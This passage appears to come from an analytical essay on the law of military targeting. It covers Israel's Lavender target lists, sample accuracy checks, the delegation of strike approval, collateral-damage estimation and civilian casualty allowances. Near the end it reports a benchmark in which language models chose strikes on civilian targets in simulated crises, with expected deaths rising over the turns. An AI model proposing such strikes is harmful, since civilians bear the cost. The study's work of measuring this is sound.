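The clearest reported case of approval by category is the army's general adoption of Lavender's lists. This followed a random sample check, described by Abraham's sources, that found the program about 90 per cent accurate. The sources also said, in an extract reproduced on the website iSideWith, that the army essentially asked them to treat the program's decision about a suspect as an order.

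All of this is anonymous testimony. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, warns that such reports are difficult to verify, and Wolf uses them as an illustration without vouching for them. The IDF says its rules require an individual assessment. No published record gives the sample's exact size or explains how it was checked.

If the sample check took place, it counts in the army's favour. Wolf puts measuring the error rate first among the precautions an army can take when its software relies on proxies, because otherwise nobody can judge which further checks are worth making. But the 90 per cent figure reportedly refers to how often the software correctly identified a person's “affiliation with Hamas”. If the checkers counted a Hamas-employed clerk as a correct result, the share of lawful targets was lower than 90 per cent. It is unclear from the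 extract whether they did.

The check also covered only classification, and an army can still find the wrong man afterwards. Common Dreams, relaying the same testimony, reports that many mistakes came from phones that suspects had passed to a son, a brother or a stranger. If the list and the tracking were each right nine times in ten, and their errors were unrelated, only 81 per cent of strikes would find a listed man who was a fighter.

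### What a sample of 300 proves

Suppose staff draw 300 names at random from a list of 10,000, check them thoroughly, and find that 270 are correct. (These numbers are also invented.) The usual formula for the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

Here p is the share of the sample that was correct and n is the sample size. The accuracy of the whole list is therefore probably between 86.6 and 93.4 per cent. A few hundred checks are enough to give this useful estimate, and the range would be much the same for a list of 37,000.

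The staff can now remove the 30 wrong names they found. About 970 of the 9,700 people they didn't check are also wrongly listed, but the staff can't tell from the sample which ones. Checking 1,200 names would halve the margin of error to 1.7 points, but the staff still wouldn't know which of the other 8,800 entries were wrong.

An average can also hide large differences within the list. Suppose half of the 300 men had very high scores and half had scores near the cut-off. If 147 of the high scorers and 123 of the others were correctly listed, the total is still 270. An officer who knows only the overall figure would treat the two groups alike, although a man near the cut-off has an 18 per cent chance of being wrongly listed and a man with a very high score has a 2 per cent chance.

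The result also stops being valid when the program changes, as when staff reportedly altered Lavender's inputs to lengthen its list. A sample drawn before such a change is weak evidence about the names produced after it.

### The defence, and the duty to look at the actual person

Defenders of this practice can point out that human analysts make mistakes too. In August 2021, American forces watched an aid worker in Kabul for hours, mistook him for a member of Islamic State, and killed him and nine other civilians with a drone strike. Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working by hand. If those analysts were wrong 15 per cent of the time, Lavender would have been more accurate. Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to do worse than people.

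The law does not require certainty either. Sari recounts that the states drafting the Protocol rejected an absolute duty to get the target right as unrealistic, and settled for a duty to make every feasible effort. States differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief that goes beyond speculation. A probability of 90 per cent easily passes the Norwegian test and arguably passes most of the others. Because Lavender scored each person separately, a defender could also argue that a machine had individually checked everyone on the list.

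The ICRC holds that only people may decide whether a target is lawful, so on its view a score plus a check that the target is male cannot be enough. Sari replies that Article 57 doesn't specify who or what must carry out each element of verification. He would let a machine do all of it in some circumstances, provided that it can meet the required threshold of doubt and that the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. But if people can feasibly do the check with more confidence than the machine, he thinks the duty requires them to do it, other things being equal.

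That condition is a problem for the defence, because the army found that one name in ten was wrong by comparing Lavender's output with its own staff's judgments and treating the staff's judgments as correct. By that measure, a manual check was more accurate than the software. In checking the sample, staff also showed that they could check at least several hundred names by hand.

The standards of certainty don't remove this difficulty, because they specify how sure the attacker must be without specifying how much effort the attacker must make to check. An officer who is 90 per cent sure but could become much surer by opening a file has not yet done everything feasible. Checking that the man was male adds little because, according to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, being a male of military age is not enough on its own to justify an attack.

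Wolf accepts that armies may weigh the time checking takes, since reviewers who spend longer on each name get through fewer names, and some real fighters escape. He also reasons that a further check is more valuable when a program makes more errors. For example, a reviewer who takes ten minutes per name and catches half of the wrong ones needs 50 hours to review 300 names. If one name in ten is wrong, the reviewer spares 15 people, at a little over three hours of work for each. If one in a hundred is wrong, sparing each person takes about 33 hours. An error rate of 10 per cent is therefore a reason to keep the individual check, although the army reportedly considered that rate low enough to drop the check.

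The required certainty probably also varies with the military advantage and the risk that a mistake would create, a view Sari favours. A commander might reasonably act on 90 per cent certainty when a suspected launcher crew is about to fire, but the same figure is a weaker basis for bombing a low-ranking suspect asleep at home with his family.

Some strikes on men from Lavender's list may still have been lawful, because staff may have had other evidence about them or no practical way to obtain more. The reported general permission is harder to defend than any single strike, because it excused officers from looking further even when they had time and access to the target's file. Which checks are feasible depends on the circumstances of each attack, and a sample taken in October could not establish those circumstances for a strike in November.

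## Who may approve a strike

Somebody has to approve each strike, even when an army has approved the category of targets in advance. Armies decide beforehand which ranks hold that power and for which strikes. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, RUSI, 2026) describes the British method. A Targeting and Effects Directive defines what forces may target and who may take which decisions. If a strike puts civilians at risk, staff must estimate and reduce the risk, and then somebody with the authority must accept what remains. Ministers and senior officials keep the decisions on the most sensitive targets. In the United States, the four-star headquarters for a region usually writes the detailed rules first. Just Security notes that these rules include procedures for lower commanders to request more authority.

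### Target type, location and expected harm

Some strikes need no further approval. During the war against Islamic State, the American air commander John Hesterman said that pilots who saw the enemy firing on coalition forces could strike without asking anybody, and that pilots on planned strikes had permission before take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he treated strikes differently if they might endanger civilians. The military website Fighter Sweep reports that six anonymous defence officials described a sliding scale of probable civilian casualties for such strikes, which depended on the target's value and location.

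An army might apply such rules to the shell warehouse at the edge of a town like this (the ranks and numbers are invented):

| Situation of the warehouse | Who may approve the strike |
|---|---|
| Open ground, no civilian deaths expected | Colonel |
| Flats across the road, one to three deaths expected | One-star general |
| Flats across the road, more than three expected | Three-star general |
| Next to a hospital, whatever the estimate | Four-star general |
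| Inside a power station, whatever the estimate | Defence minister |

If the colonel's staff expect five deaths in the flats, they can send the case to the three-star general with the evidence, the proposed weapon, the casualty estimate and the lawyer's advice. The general can approve the strike, refuse it or ask for more information. The staff can also look for a smaller bomb, or a time when fewer people are there, that lowers the estimate to three so that the one-star general may decide. Changing the plan in this way makes the strike less dangerous for the people in the flats, but the rule also gives hurried staff a reason to lower the estimate without changing the plan.

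The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, gives two reasons for having senior commanders decide on riskier strikes. They probably understand the wider campaign better, which helps them judge the military advantage, and they control more resources for extra precautions. For example, a three-star general can move a surveillance drone to watch the flats for a day, whereas a colonel may have to ask for one.

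### Why more strikes mean a lower approving rank

Suppose a general spends two hours a day on approvals and ten minutes on each case, which allows 12 decisions a day. If ten colonels receive the same power and each spends four hours a day on it, they can decide 240 cases a day at ten minutes each. Delegation therefore doesn't have to shorten the review, but it will if headquarters then demands 500 strikes a day from the same colonels without increasing their hours.

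Delegation also removes steps that can delay or block a strike. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* summarises a leaked 2013 study of American drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia. Seven decision makers, including the president, had to approve each strike, and any one of them could stop it. If each had independently objected to one case in 20, about 30 per cent of cases would have been blocked. Those objections might have saved some civilians but might also have let some dangerous men escape. That process could work for a few strikes on named individuals, but not for hundreds a day.

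### The campaign against Islamic State

For the first year of the American air war that began in August 2014, only the four-star commander of US Central Command (CENTCOM), in Florida, could approve strikes likely to cause significant civilian casualties. *Gradualism to a Fault* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), by the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, describes how this authority then moved down the ranks. In September 2015 it went to Sean MacFarland, the three-star general commanding the campaign, who passed it to one-star generals overseeing the "strike cells" in Baghdad and Erbil. About a year later his successor, Stephen Townsend, extended it to colonels. Lambeth writes that only then were there enough approvers to make decisions around the clock.

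The military publicly confirmed the first part of this. Steve Warren, its spokesman in Baghdad, said in Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016) that requests no longer had to go "all the way to Tampa", though the gravest cases still might. He added that once higher headquarters had seen the same type of target often enough, such as oil trucks, it might tell the lower command, "You don't need to show us that anymore." The officer who receives the authority to approve these strikes still has to find out who is near each truck.

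Warren insisted that the change did "not translate to more civilian casualties". But Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), which relied on anonymous officials and Pentagon data, reported that the allowable level of civilian casualties had risen over the same period. Nobody can therefore use the casualty record to isolate the effect of lowering the required rank. The number of bombs also doesn't show how much delegation sped up the war, because it passed 3,000 a month in November 2015, well before the colonels had authority, and the list of permitted targets had also grown by then.

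A directive of December 2016 went further for the battle of Mosul, letting American advisers with Iraqi brigades deliver air strikes and artillery fire directly. One of them, an officer named Browning, said in the Associated Press's *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* that such support would previously have gone through "a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad". After civilians died in a building in Mosul in March 2017, reporters asked whether the looser rules were to blame. Commanders denied it, and the Army's chief of staff said Islamic State might have blown up the building, according to The Washington Times (2017).

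### What local commanders know, and what they lack

Browning ran his operations room from an abandoned house near the front. An officer in that position may know which road the enemy used that morning and which families refused to leave. A general in Florida would get this information late, in summary, or never. When a vehicle is firing at troops nearby, the local officer also best understands what destroying it would achieve.

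Lower-level commanders usually have less help at hand. One legal adviser can serve one general, but twenty colonels in separate places need twenty advisers or must share them by radio. Intelligence that is too secret or too bulky to send forward may stay at headquarters. A local commander may also not know about strikes ordered by others nearby. Suppose one officer hits a depot at noon, and the people living around it take shelter in a workshop two streets away. At two o'clock another officer, relying on a photograph taken that morning, approves a strike on the workshop as an empty building. Both officers have followed the rules, but the second officer's estimate of civilian harm is wrong because the first strike drove people into the workshop.

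Tollast and colleagues have a similar worry about allies. One force may have marked a site as too dangerous for civilians, while an ally's unconnected system lists it as a legitimate target. They also give the example of a mobile-phone mast that the enemy uses to control drones but that civilians and friendly troops also need. Shared maps and databases, which Maven and similar platforms provide, could reduce these dangers a good deal if local officers have access to them and someone keeps them up to date.

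### Israel's order of October 2023

The reported Israeli change was much faster than the American one. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, the high command let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of militants and military sites that had not been priorities in earlier wars. A New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), reports that the order covered even the lowest-ranking fighters and let these officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike. The officers needed a senior commander's approval only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic, and senior commanders regularly gave it. Senior generals, or sometimes politicians, approved strikes that endangered far more people when the target was one of a handful of Hamas leaders.

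The evidence is stronger than for most claims about Israeli targeting. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymously, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. It also checked the orders with officers who knew their content. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, citing the scale of the attack and Hamas's practice of operating among civilians, but said its methods had consistently followed the law. Ynet reported that the military denied the allegations, which is consistent with this acknowledgment if the military was denying that it broke the law, not that its rules had changed.

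The order matters for the dispute over Lavender. Three officers told Kingsley that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant just because the database listed him. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. That safeguard works only if the superior asks how the analyst reached the conclusion. After 7 October, the superior who approved the strike could be a mid-ranking officer under the same pressure to find more targets, and no one more senior had to review the case unless an exception applied. The army began tightening some of its rules in November 2023.

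### The American change of 2025

At a meeting with leaders of US Africa Command in February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that loosened controls on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. Under President Biden, planned strikes of this kind had gone through the Joint Staff and the executive branch. CBS News reported the change, citing anonymous officials, and Hegseth confirmed the report on social media. CBS could not establish whether other commands received the same directive.

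In Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, an official said the new rules let high-ranking officers strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. The official said commanders had blamed White House involvement for missed chances to hit targets that soon move. Wes Bryant, a special operations veteran, told The Spokesman-Review that strikes had been "caught at chokepoints". A senior defence official quoted by CBS accepted that the change could damage armed groups faster but said it raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

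This change moved authority from the White House to senior commanders, who have large staffs and their own lawyers. It is a smaller step down the chain of command than Israel's, at least on paper. The condition about designation is weaker than it may sound, because calling an organisation terrorist is a political decision and doesn't establish that a particular man fights for it.

### Who approved targets in Iran

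Official statements about the 2026 campaign against Iran establish little about who approved strikes beyond the claim that people made the decisions. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told a Senate committee, adding that AI was "not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN, May 2026). Neither named the approving ranks or said how many people held the authority. The Pentagon also pointed to a 2023 directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that phrase applies to the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and leaves "appropriate" undefined.

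Michael Kurilla, who led CENTCOM until 2025, said that the command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute" more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it against Iran. If he meant "dynamically" in the doctrinal sense, staff could not have scheduled those strikes long in advance, and somebody had to approve them that same day. One person approving them all would have had less than two minutes for each, but twenty people on duty around the clock would have had almost half an hour. By contrast, a single general could have approved a list of several hundred prepared targets, such as air bases, before the war.

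"Humans make decisions" would be true in all these cases, including one where a general signed a long list after reading only the summary. The statements are good evidence that the Pentagon had not formally handed approval to software, but very weak evidence about how closely anyone examined a given target. The investigation into the school strike could reveal more, since it has to find out what information the approving commander had. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the question would be whether it was reasonable to rely on that intelligence, including any AI output in it.

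### The case for delegating more in a major war

European planners are preparing for a war with Russia in which the old ways of approving strikes would probably not work. Tollast and colleagues contrast counter-terrorism, which involves a planned operation every few weeks and a few unexpected targets a day, with a war that involves hundreds of targets a day. Ministers and generals used to following each sensitive strike could not keep up, and the enemy would be jamming their communications. Mid-level or even junior commanders would have to make most decisions, especially on targets that appear unexpectedly.

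An unnamed European general mentioned in the study wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, though not necessarily to strike them all. If he did want to strike them all, and each decision took 20 minutes, the approvals alone would take 1,000 hours of work a day, or about 42 people on duty at all times.

Tollast and colleagues expect that, with more delegation, some local commanders will cause significant civilian harm, and say ministers will bear the political consequences of actions they did not control. An official at the Ministry of Defence told them that the public now sees the damage instantly on social media and demands answers from ministers, which is likely to make ministers more cautious just when the fighting requires more delegation.

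The study therefore recommends that ministers set more precise limits for the officers who are given authority. It also calls for clear frameworks for human control and accountability, training for decentralised decisions, and common procedures among allies. It sharply criticises the team behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, for the principle that legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it", on the grounds that checks take time. Some practitioners told the researchers they doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards because Britain's enemies ignore them, but an enemy's breaches do not release Britain from its duties to civilians. Four defence and technology companies, Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, supported the research. RUSI says it remained independent, and the criticism of the targeting programme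 makes that claim more credible.

Hart, the retired air vice-marshal who advises Oracle, goes further in his article for the journal of NATO's air power centre. He wants NATO to delegate authority before a war and adjust it with a "command rheostat". At one setting, senior leaders would keep tight control of strategic targets, especially where a strike could lead to nuclear escalation. At another, units could engage enemy artillery and missiles immediately, in some cases with no human decision on the individual target. As safeguards, he proposes assuring the software and its data, and training commanders, lawyers and politicians.

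Hart's best argument concerns broken communications more than the number of targets. If an attack cuts off a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian fighter and Finnish ground troops from headquarters, they have to decide for themselves or stop fighting. Hart would give them local computing power and shared data so they can keep working. That would replace some of the missing intelligence, but he doesn't explain how a cut-off unit would get legal advice on a difficult case. A military could prepare for this by limiting such units to targets whose legality is usually clear, such as a battery firing from open country.

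### What the law requires of the approver

IHL does not reserve the decision for any rank. When a general gives a captain the power to approve strikes, the captain also takes on the duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The general still has duties under Articles 86 and 87, which require commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates. A general who has information that a captain is about to commit a breach must do what is feasible to stop it.

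To make the judgements that Article 57 requires, the captain also needs current information about the target and the people near it, some understanding of what the strike would achieve, and the freedom to refuse or wait. Sari's conclusion that verification concerns the actual person or object applies at every rank. If headquarters could feasibly have supplied a missing drone image or kept the decision with someone better placed, it will struggle to argue that the captain's ignorance was unavoidable.

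By this test, some targets suit delegation better than others. When a launcher is firing at nearby troops, a junior commander can often see both the threat and the ground around it. A strike on a low-ranking suspect asleep in a crowded block of flats is much harder to judge. The advantage is small and depends on the wider campaign, and the officer can only estimate the deaths it has to justify. Israel's order reportedly gave mid-ranking officers authority over strikes of this second kind.

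## Fixed allowances for civilian deaths

An Israeli order in October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. This kind of limit is a casualty allowance, a preset maximum number of expected civilian deaths for strikes that an officer of a given rank may approve. US doctrine called it the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. To apply it, an officer needs an estimate of how many civilians the strike will kill, so any error in the estimate carries over into the approval.

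### How staff estimate civilian deaths

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method, which has five levels. A later edition has replaced it, so some details may have changed. At each of the first four levels, staff look up the weapon's hazard radius, which covers its usual aiming error and the reach of its blast and fragments, and draw that distance around the target. If no civilian building or other protected object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and they stop. If one does, the estimate is "high" and they move to the next level, which shrinks the dangerous area by restricting the weapon or how it is used.

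A "low" estimate still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing unprotected in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, the bomb must explode underground or inside the target. Staff then assume that civilians are indoors and that falling masonry is the main danger to them, so they check that nearby buildings would suffer less than 1 per cent structural damage.

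Planners can reduce the danger to civilians in several ways. Most fragments fly forwards, so a pilot bombing the shell warehouse from the earlier example can fly parallel to the flats across the road instead of towards them. The planners can also move the aim point to the far end of the warehouse. Some choices protect one group of civilians but increase the danger to another. For example, a bomb that bursts in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to people outdoors.

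Staff estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth level, when people or buildings remain inside the area after all this. In simplified form, the sum is:

expected deaths = floor area affected × people per unit of area × share of them killed

Suppose the blast would affect 600 square metres of the flats, which hold four people per 100 square metres at night and one by day, and half the people there would die. The estimate is 12 deaths at night and three by day. If the flats have a strong concrete frame and only a quarter would die, the night figure falls to six. With an allowance of ten, an officer could therefore approve the night strike if the staff believe the building is concrete, but not if they believe it is brick. (All these numbers are invented.)

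### What the estimate leaves out

According to the Joint Chiefs, the method assumes that the weapon works and that the crew delivers it as planned. It excludes passing cars and pedestrians whose presence staff cannot predict. It also excludes secondary explosions, which could be the largest danger when the target is a warehouse full of shells. The instruction says commanders should keep that risk in mind, but the method gives them no figure for it. A count of deaths also leaves out injuries and damage to civilian property, both of which belong in the proportionality judgement.

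The American strike in Mosul in March 2017 involved two of these gaps. According to the military's account, reported by Defense Daily, a bomb killed two snipers on the second floor of a building and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

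Population figures can be poor even when staff have time to use them. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team relied on old census figures. In Gaza, the army often used a simple statistical model. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, adds that the model relied mainly on phone activity across broad areas. In earlier operations, the army had usually tracked the particular building. Phone activity is a doubtful guide to how many people remain in an area during a war, because people who cannot charge their phones look much like people who have left.

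Armies could correct such errors by comparing their estimates with the deaths that followed. Garlasco said in 2021 that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon do this properly. A Pentagon spokesman replied that isolating how far one tool reduces civilian casualties is generally impractical, since so much else affects them. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the non-profit group CNA, strongly disagreed, saying that predicted and actual harm do differ. The spokesman is right that a tool's benefit is hard to measure, but checking its predictions against actual deaths is simpler. Without that check, nobody knows whether attacks expected to kill 12 civilians usually kill six or 24.

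### The American cut-off value

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traces the American allowances to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. He was running the cell that operated Predator drones when one found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but Omar drove away. Gersten told Defense Daily that US Central Command held a conference some months later to set allowances in advance, so that a commander could say, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in."

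On this account, the number was used to end arguments with lawyers. This is one participant's recollection two decades later, and Gersten clearly thought that lawyers had too much say. The formal procedure, by contrast, required the commander to ask a higher authority, in some cases the defence secretary or the president, if a strike was likely to kill more civilians than the cut-off value.

The numbers varied with the war and the target. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a reported limit of 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. The term "cut-off value" was in use by 2011. Gersten said that a strike on Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30, while the value for a low-level commander was typically zero. The value was also zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, so any expected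 civilian death meant referring the strike to a higher authority.

Gersten later served as a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State. When he needed an allowance as high as 14 or 15 civilian deaths, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for approval. Gersten recalled that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". From his recollection alone, we can't tell whether he only asked for strikes that deserved approval or whether the call had become a formality.

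The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not found them effective or useful. Garlasco also thought they served little purpose, because nobody could trust the estimates behind them. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected to the zero value. He argued that it went far beyond what the law requires and that it prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

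Other people who work on civilian harm regretted the loss. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that setting a number forces commanders and officials to discuss, before a campaign begins, what harm they will accept. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that civilians fare better when the number is lower. But a low number usually comes with other instructions to be careful, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement is due to the number itself.

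### The allowances reported in Gaza

Two of the intelligence officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's April 2024 investigation said that the army allowed a set number of civilian deaths for each junior fighter whom Lavender marked. In the first weeks of the war the number was 15 or 20, according to Common Dreams' account of their testimony. For senior Hamas officials, the army authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians.

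The New York Times investigation of December 2024 reported similar figures from many more sources. Besides the limit of 20, it found that senior officers approved some strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could each endanger over 100 civilians. According to Ynet's summary, officers in earlier operations had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, had sometimes accepted up to five casualties, and had rarely accepted ten or more.

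The two investigations may share some sources, and stories such as Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) only repeat the newspaper's findings. The figure of 20 is still well supported for one that comes from a secret order, because of how the newspaper checked it. The figure of 15 depends on Abraham's sources alone.

An allowance is a ceiling, so it doesn't show how many civilians died in a typical strike. Common Dreams quotes an entrepreneur who calculated that with 20 civilians allowed for one target, about 95 per cent of those killed would be civilians. This is true only if every strike used the full allowance and killed one fighter. Kingsley's investigation cites 136 strikes, documented by Airwars, that each killed at least 15 people. This is evidence that very deadly strikes were common, but it doesn't show how many deaths the approving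 officers had expected.

A second order, issued at 10.50 p.m. on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials told the newspaper that this was a precaution meant to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at West Point, replied that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota of deaths they were free to use.

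The figures partly support the officials. At the army's pace of about 537 targets a day in the first five days, a daily limit of 500 expected civilian deaths allowed an average of less than one per target, far below the 20 allowed for each strike. If every strike had used the full 20, officers would have had to stop after 25 strikes a day. But the army removed the daily limit two days later, after which officers could approve as many strikes as they considered lawful. The allowance for each strike remained, and Schmitt's worry about a quota applies equally to it.

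When the army tightened its rules from November 2023, Ynet reports, it halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in low-priority strikes.

The military told the newspaper that its methods were lawful and that conditions in Gaza were "unprecedented and hardly comparable" to other wars, partly because of Hamas's tunnels and use of human shields. These conditions matter legally because a tunnel under a house can make the house a military objective, and fighters among civilians make some harm harder to avoid. But they don't explain why the same number of civilian deaths should be allowed for every low-ranking fighter, including a man asleep in an ordinary flat. The military also did not confirm any particular figure in the reported reply.

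### Two strikes with ten expected deaths

Suppose an officer has an allowance of 15 civilian deaths and receives two proposals, each estimated to kill ten civilians. One is to bomb a low-ranking fighter at home, and the other is to bomb a rocket crew about to fire on 200 soldiers.

| | Fighter at home | Crew about to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 10 | 10 |
| With an allowance of 15 | The officer may approve | The officer may approve |
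| With an allowance of 5 | The case goes to a higher rank | The case goes to a higher rank |
| Military advantage | The enemy loses one junior fighter | The salvo does not hit the soldiers |
| Cost of waiting | Probably small | The crew fires |

No fixed allowance can distinguish these two cases, because it covers only the first row, and proportionality also depends on the military advantage. An attack expected to kill ten civilians may be lawful if it stops the salvo, though lawyers could disagree if the rockets were inaccurate or the soldiers were under good cover. The same number of deaths is very hard to justify for killing one junior fighter whose death changes little.

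Before weighing the ten deaths, the officer also has to ask whether they are avoidable. If the fighter walks alone to a lookout post every morning, a strike there might endanger nobody else. The duty to minimise civilian harm then requires the officer to wait if feasible, even if ten deaths would not have been excessive. Waiting risks losing sight of him, but that is a small loss when his military value is modest. The officers describe the opposite timing, in which a program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted staff when a listed man reached home.

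Waiting becomes harder when the target list is long. If watching one man takes six hours of drone time, watching 100 men in a day takes 600 hours, or 25 drones in the air around the clock. An army may not have that many drones, but a shortage doesn't by itself permit it to bomb the men at home. It can leave some of them for another day, and it must judge proportionality for any strike it carries out.

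A 2023 strike described by Ynet shows how much precautions can matter. In 2014, the army wanted to destroy the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior figure in Islamic Jihad. It telephoned his neighbours and used a "roof knock", a warning given before the main attack. Everybody left, including al-Najjar, and nobody was hurt. On 10 October 2023, the army struck a house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. A warning would again have let him escape, so circumstances may not have permitted one. But the army had other precautions to consider, such as waiting until he left his relatives' house.

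### Corn's defence and Dorsey's criticism

Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and retired army lawyer (not the Gary Corn quoted earlier), defends the cut-off value as a procedural rule. As he explains it, the number determined when a commander should send the decision to a higher rank, not how many deaths were lawful. A commander still had to judge proportionality when the estimated deaths were below the cut-off, and a senior officer could lawfully approve a strike when they were above it.

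Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, regards the cut-off value as part of a longer shift towards numbers in targeting, which she fears AI decision support will reinforce. She objects that the number becomes an anchor, so an officer who knows that 15 deaths are within the limit may come to see 12 as acceptable before thinking about the target. She also objects that an officer with an allowance may start with the harm and ask only whether it is small enough, when proportionality should apply to the harm that remains after the army has taken all feasible precautions.

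Corn is right about what the rule says, and his defence works best when the allowance is zero. A junior officer then has no permitted deaths to anchor on, and a second person reviews every strike expected to kill a civilian. His defence also depends on the senior officer sometimes refusing. If the senior officer always agrees, as Gersten remembered Austin doing, referring strikes upwards may cause delay without adding much scrutiny.

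Dorsey's criticism becomes stronger as the number rises and the value of the target falls. With an allowance of 20 for a low-ranking fighter, most strikes on family homes are never referred to a more senior officer, so the number seldom serves the purpose Corn describes. Working at speed makes this worse, because comparing two numbers takes a second, while finding a way to avoid the deaths may take hours. Even Gersten's "I'm in" sounds more like permission than a prompt to think. The experiments on anchoring described earlier make Dorsey's account plausible, but none tested a casualty allowance.

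Targeting records could help show whether a particular army's allowance leaves room for judgement or has become the test. If officers often changed or refused strikes with estimates of eight or ten civilian deaths under an allowance of 15, the allowance left room for judgement, as Corn says it should. If they approved nearly everything up to 15 unchanged, it had become the test. A cluster of estimates at 14 and 15 would be a further warning, because staff might be adjusting estimates to fit the allowance.

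Removing the allowance would not fully answer Dorsey's objection, because commanders would still see an estimate of deaths, which can also anchor their judgment. They would also lose the prompt for discussion that Holewinski valued. A low allowance that varies with the target, combined with a written record of the precautions considered, would address more of the problem than a single high allowance or none.

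Using an allowance is also different from committing a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, argues that the accusation of a war crime fails because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires proof of a guilty state of mind. That defence concerns the criminal liability of individuals, and an army can break the rules on precautions even if none of its officers had the intent or knowledge required for a conviction.

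### Language models and civilian harm

If armies use language models to suggest courses of action, the models' tendency to propose harmful strikes will affect what officers see first. In October 2025, Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure this tendency by testing GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises. All three are general-purpose models without military training.

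In each crisis, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Ten were strikes on dual-use or civilian targets, and each had a fixed number of expected deaths. For each number, Drinkall averaged the deaths from three historical attacks on similar places. A strike on a bridge counted as five deaths, one on a railway station as 30 and one on a hospital as 210.

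LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on purely civilian targets per crisis, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. Only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. A crisis could involve up to 252 actions, and these strikes were a small share of them, but about two-thirds of LLaMA's runs and one-sixth of Gemini's included at least one. The average number of deaths attached to a dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a single-question test would not detect.

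Drinkall calls the averages a measure of tolerance for civilian harm, but they are rough. A model that bombed ten bridges and a hospital would score lower (23.6) than one that bombed only a single railway station (30). The fixed values also ignore warnings, the time of day and how many people live nearby. Drinkall presents them as suitable only for comparing models.

The benchmark gives no value to strikes on military targets, so it cannot show how many bystander deaths a model would allow in a strike on a rocket crew or a fighter at home, which is what a casualty allowance sets. Testing this would require varying the number of people near the same military target, then varying the target's value while keeping the number of people the same. A model that applied a fixed cut-off would give the same answer for the fighter and the crew.

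## Keeping a long target list up to date

A check that was sound in January may be out of date by June, because buildings change use, people leave and families move in. An army with a target bank therefore has to keep repeating its checks, and each new entry adds to the work.

### From first entry to cancellation

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and military agencies and commands must keep the record under that number current, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains.

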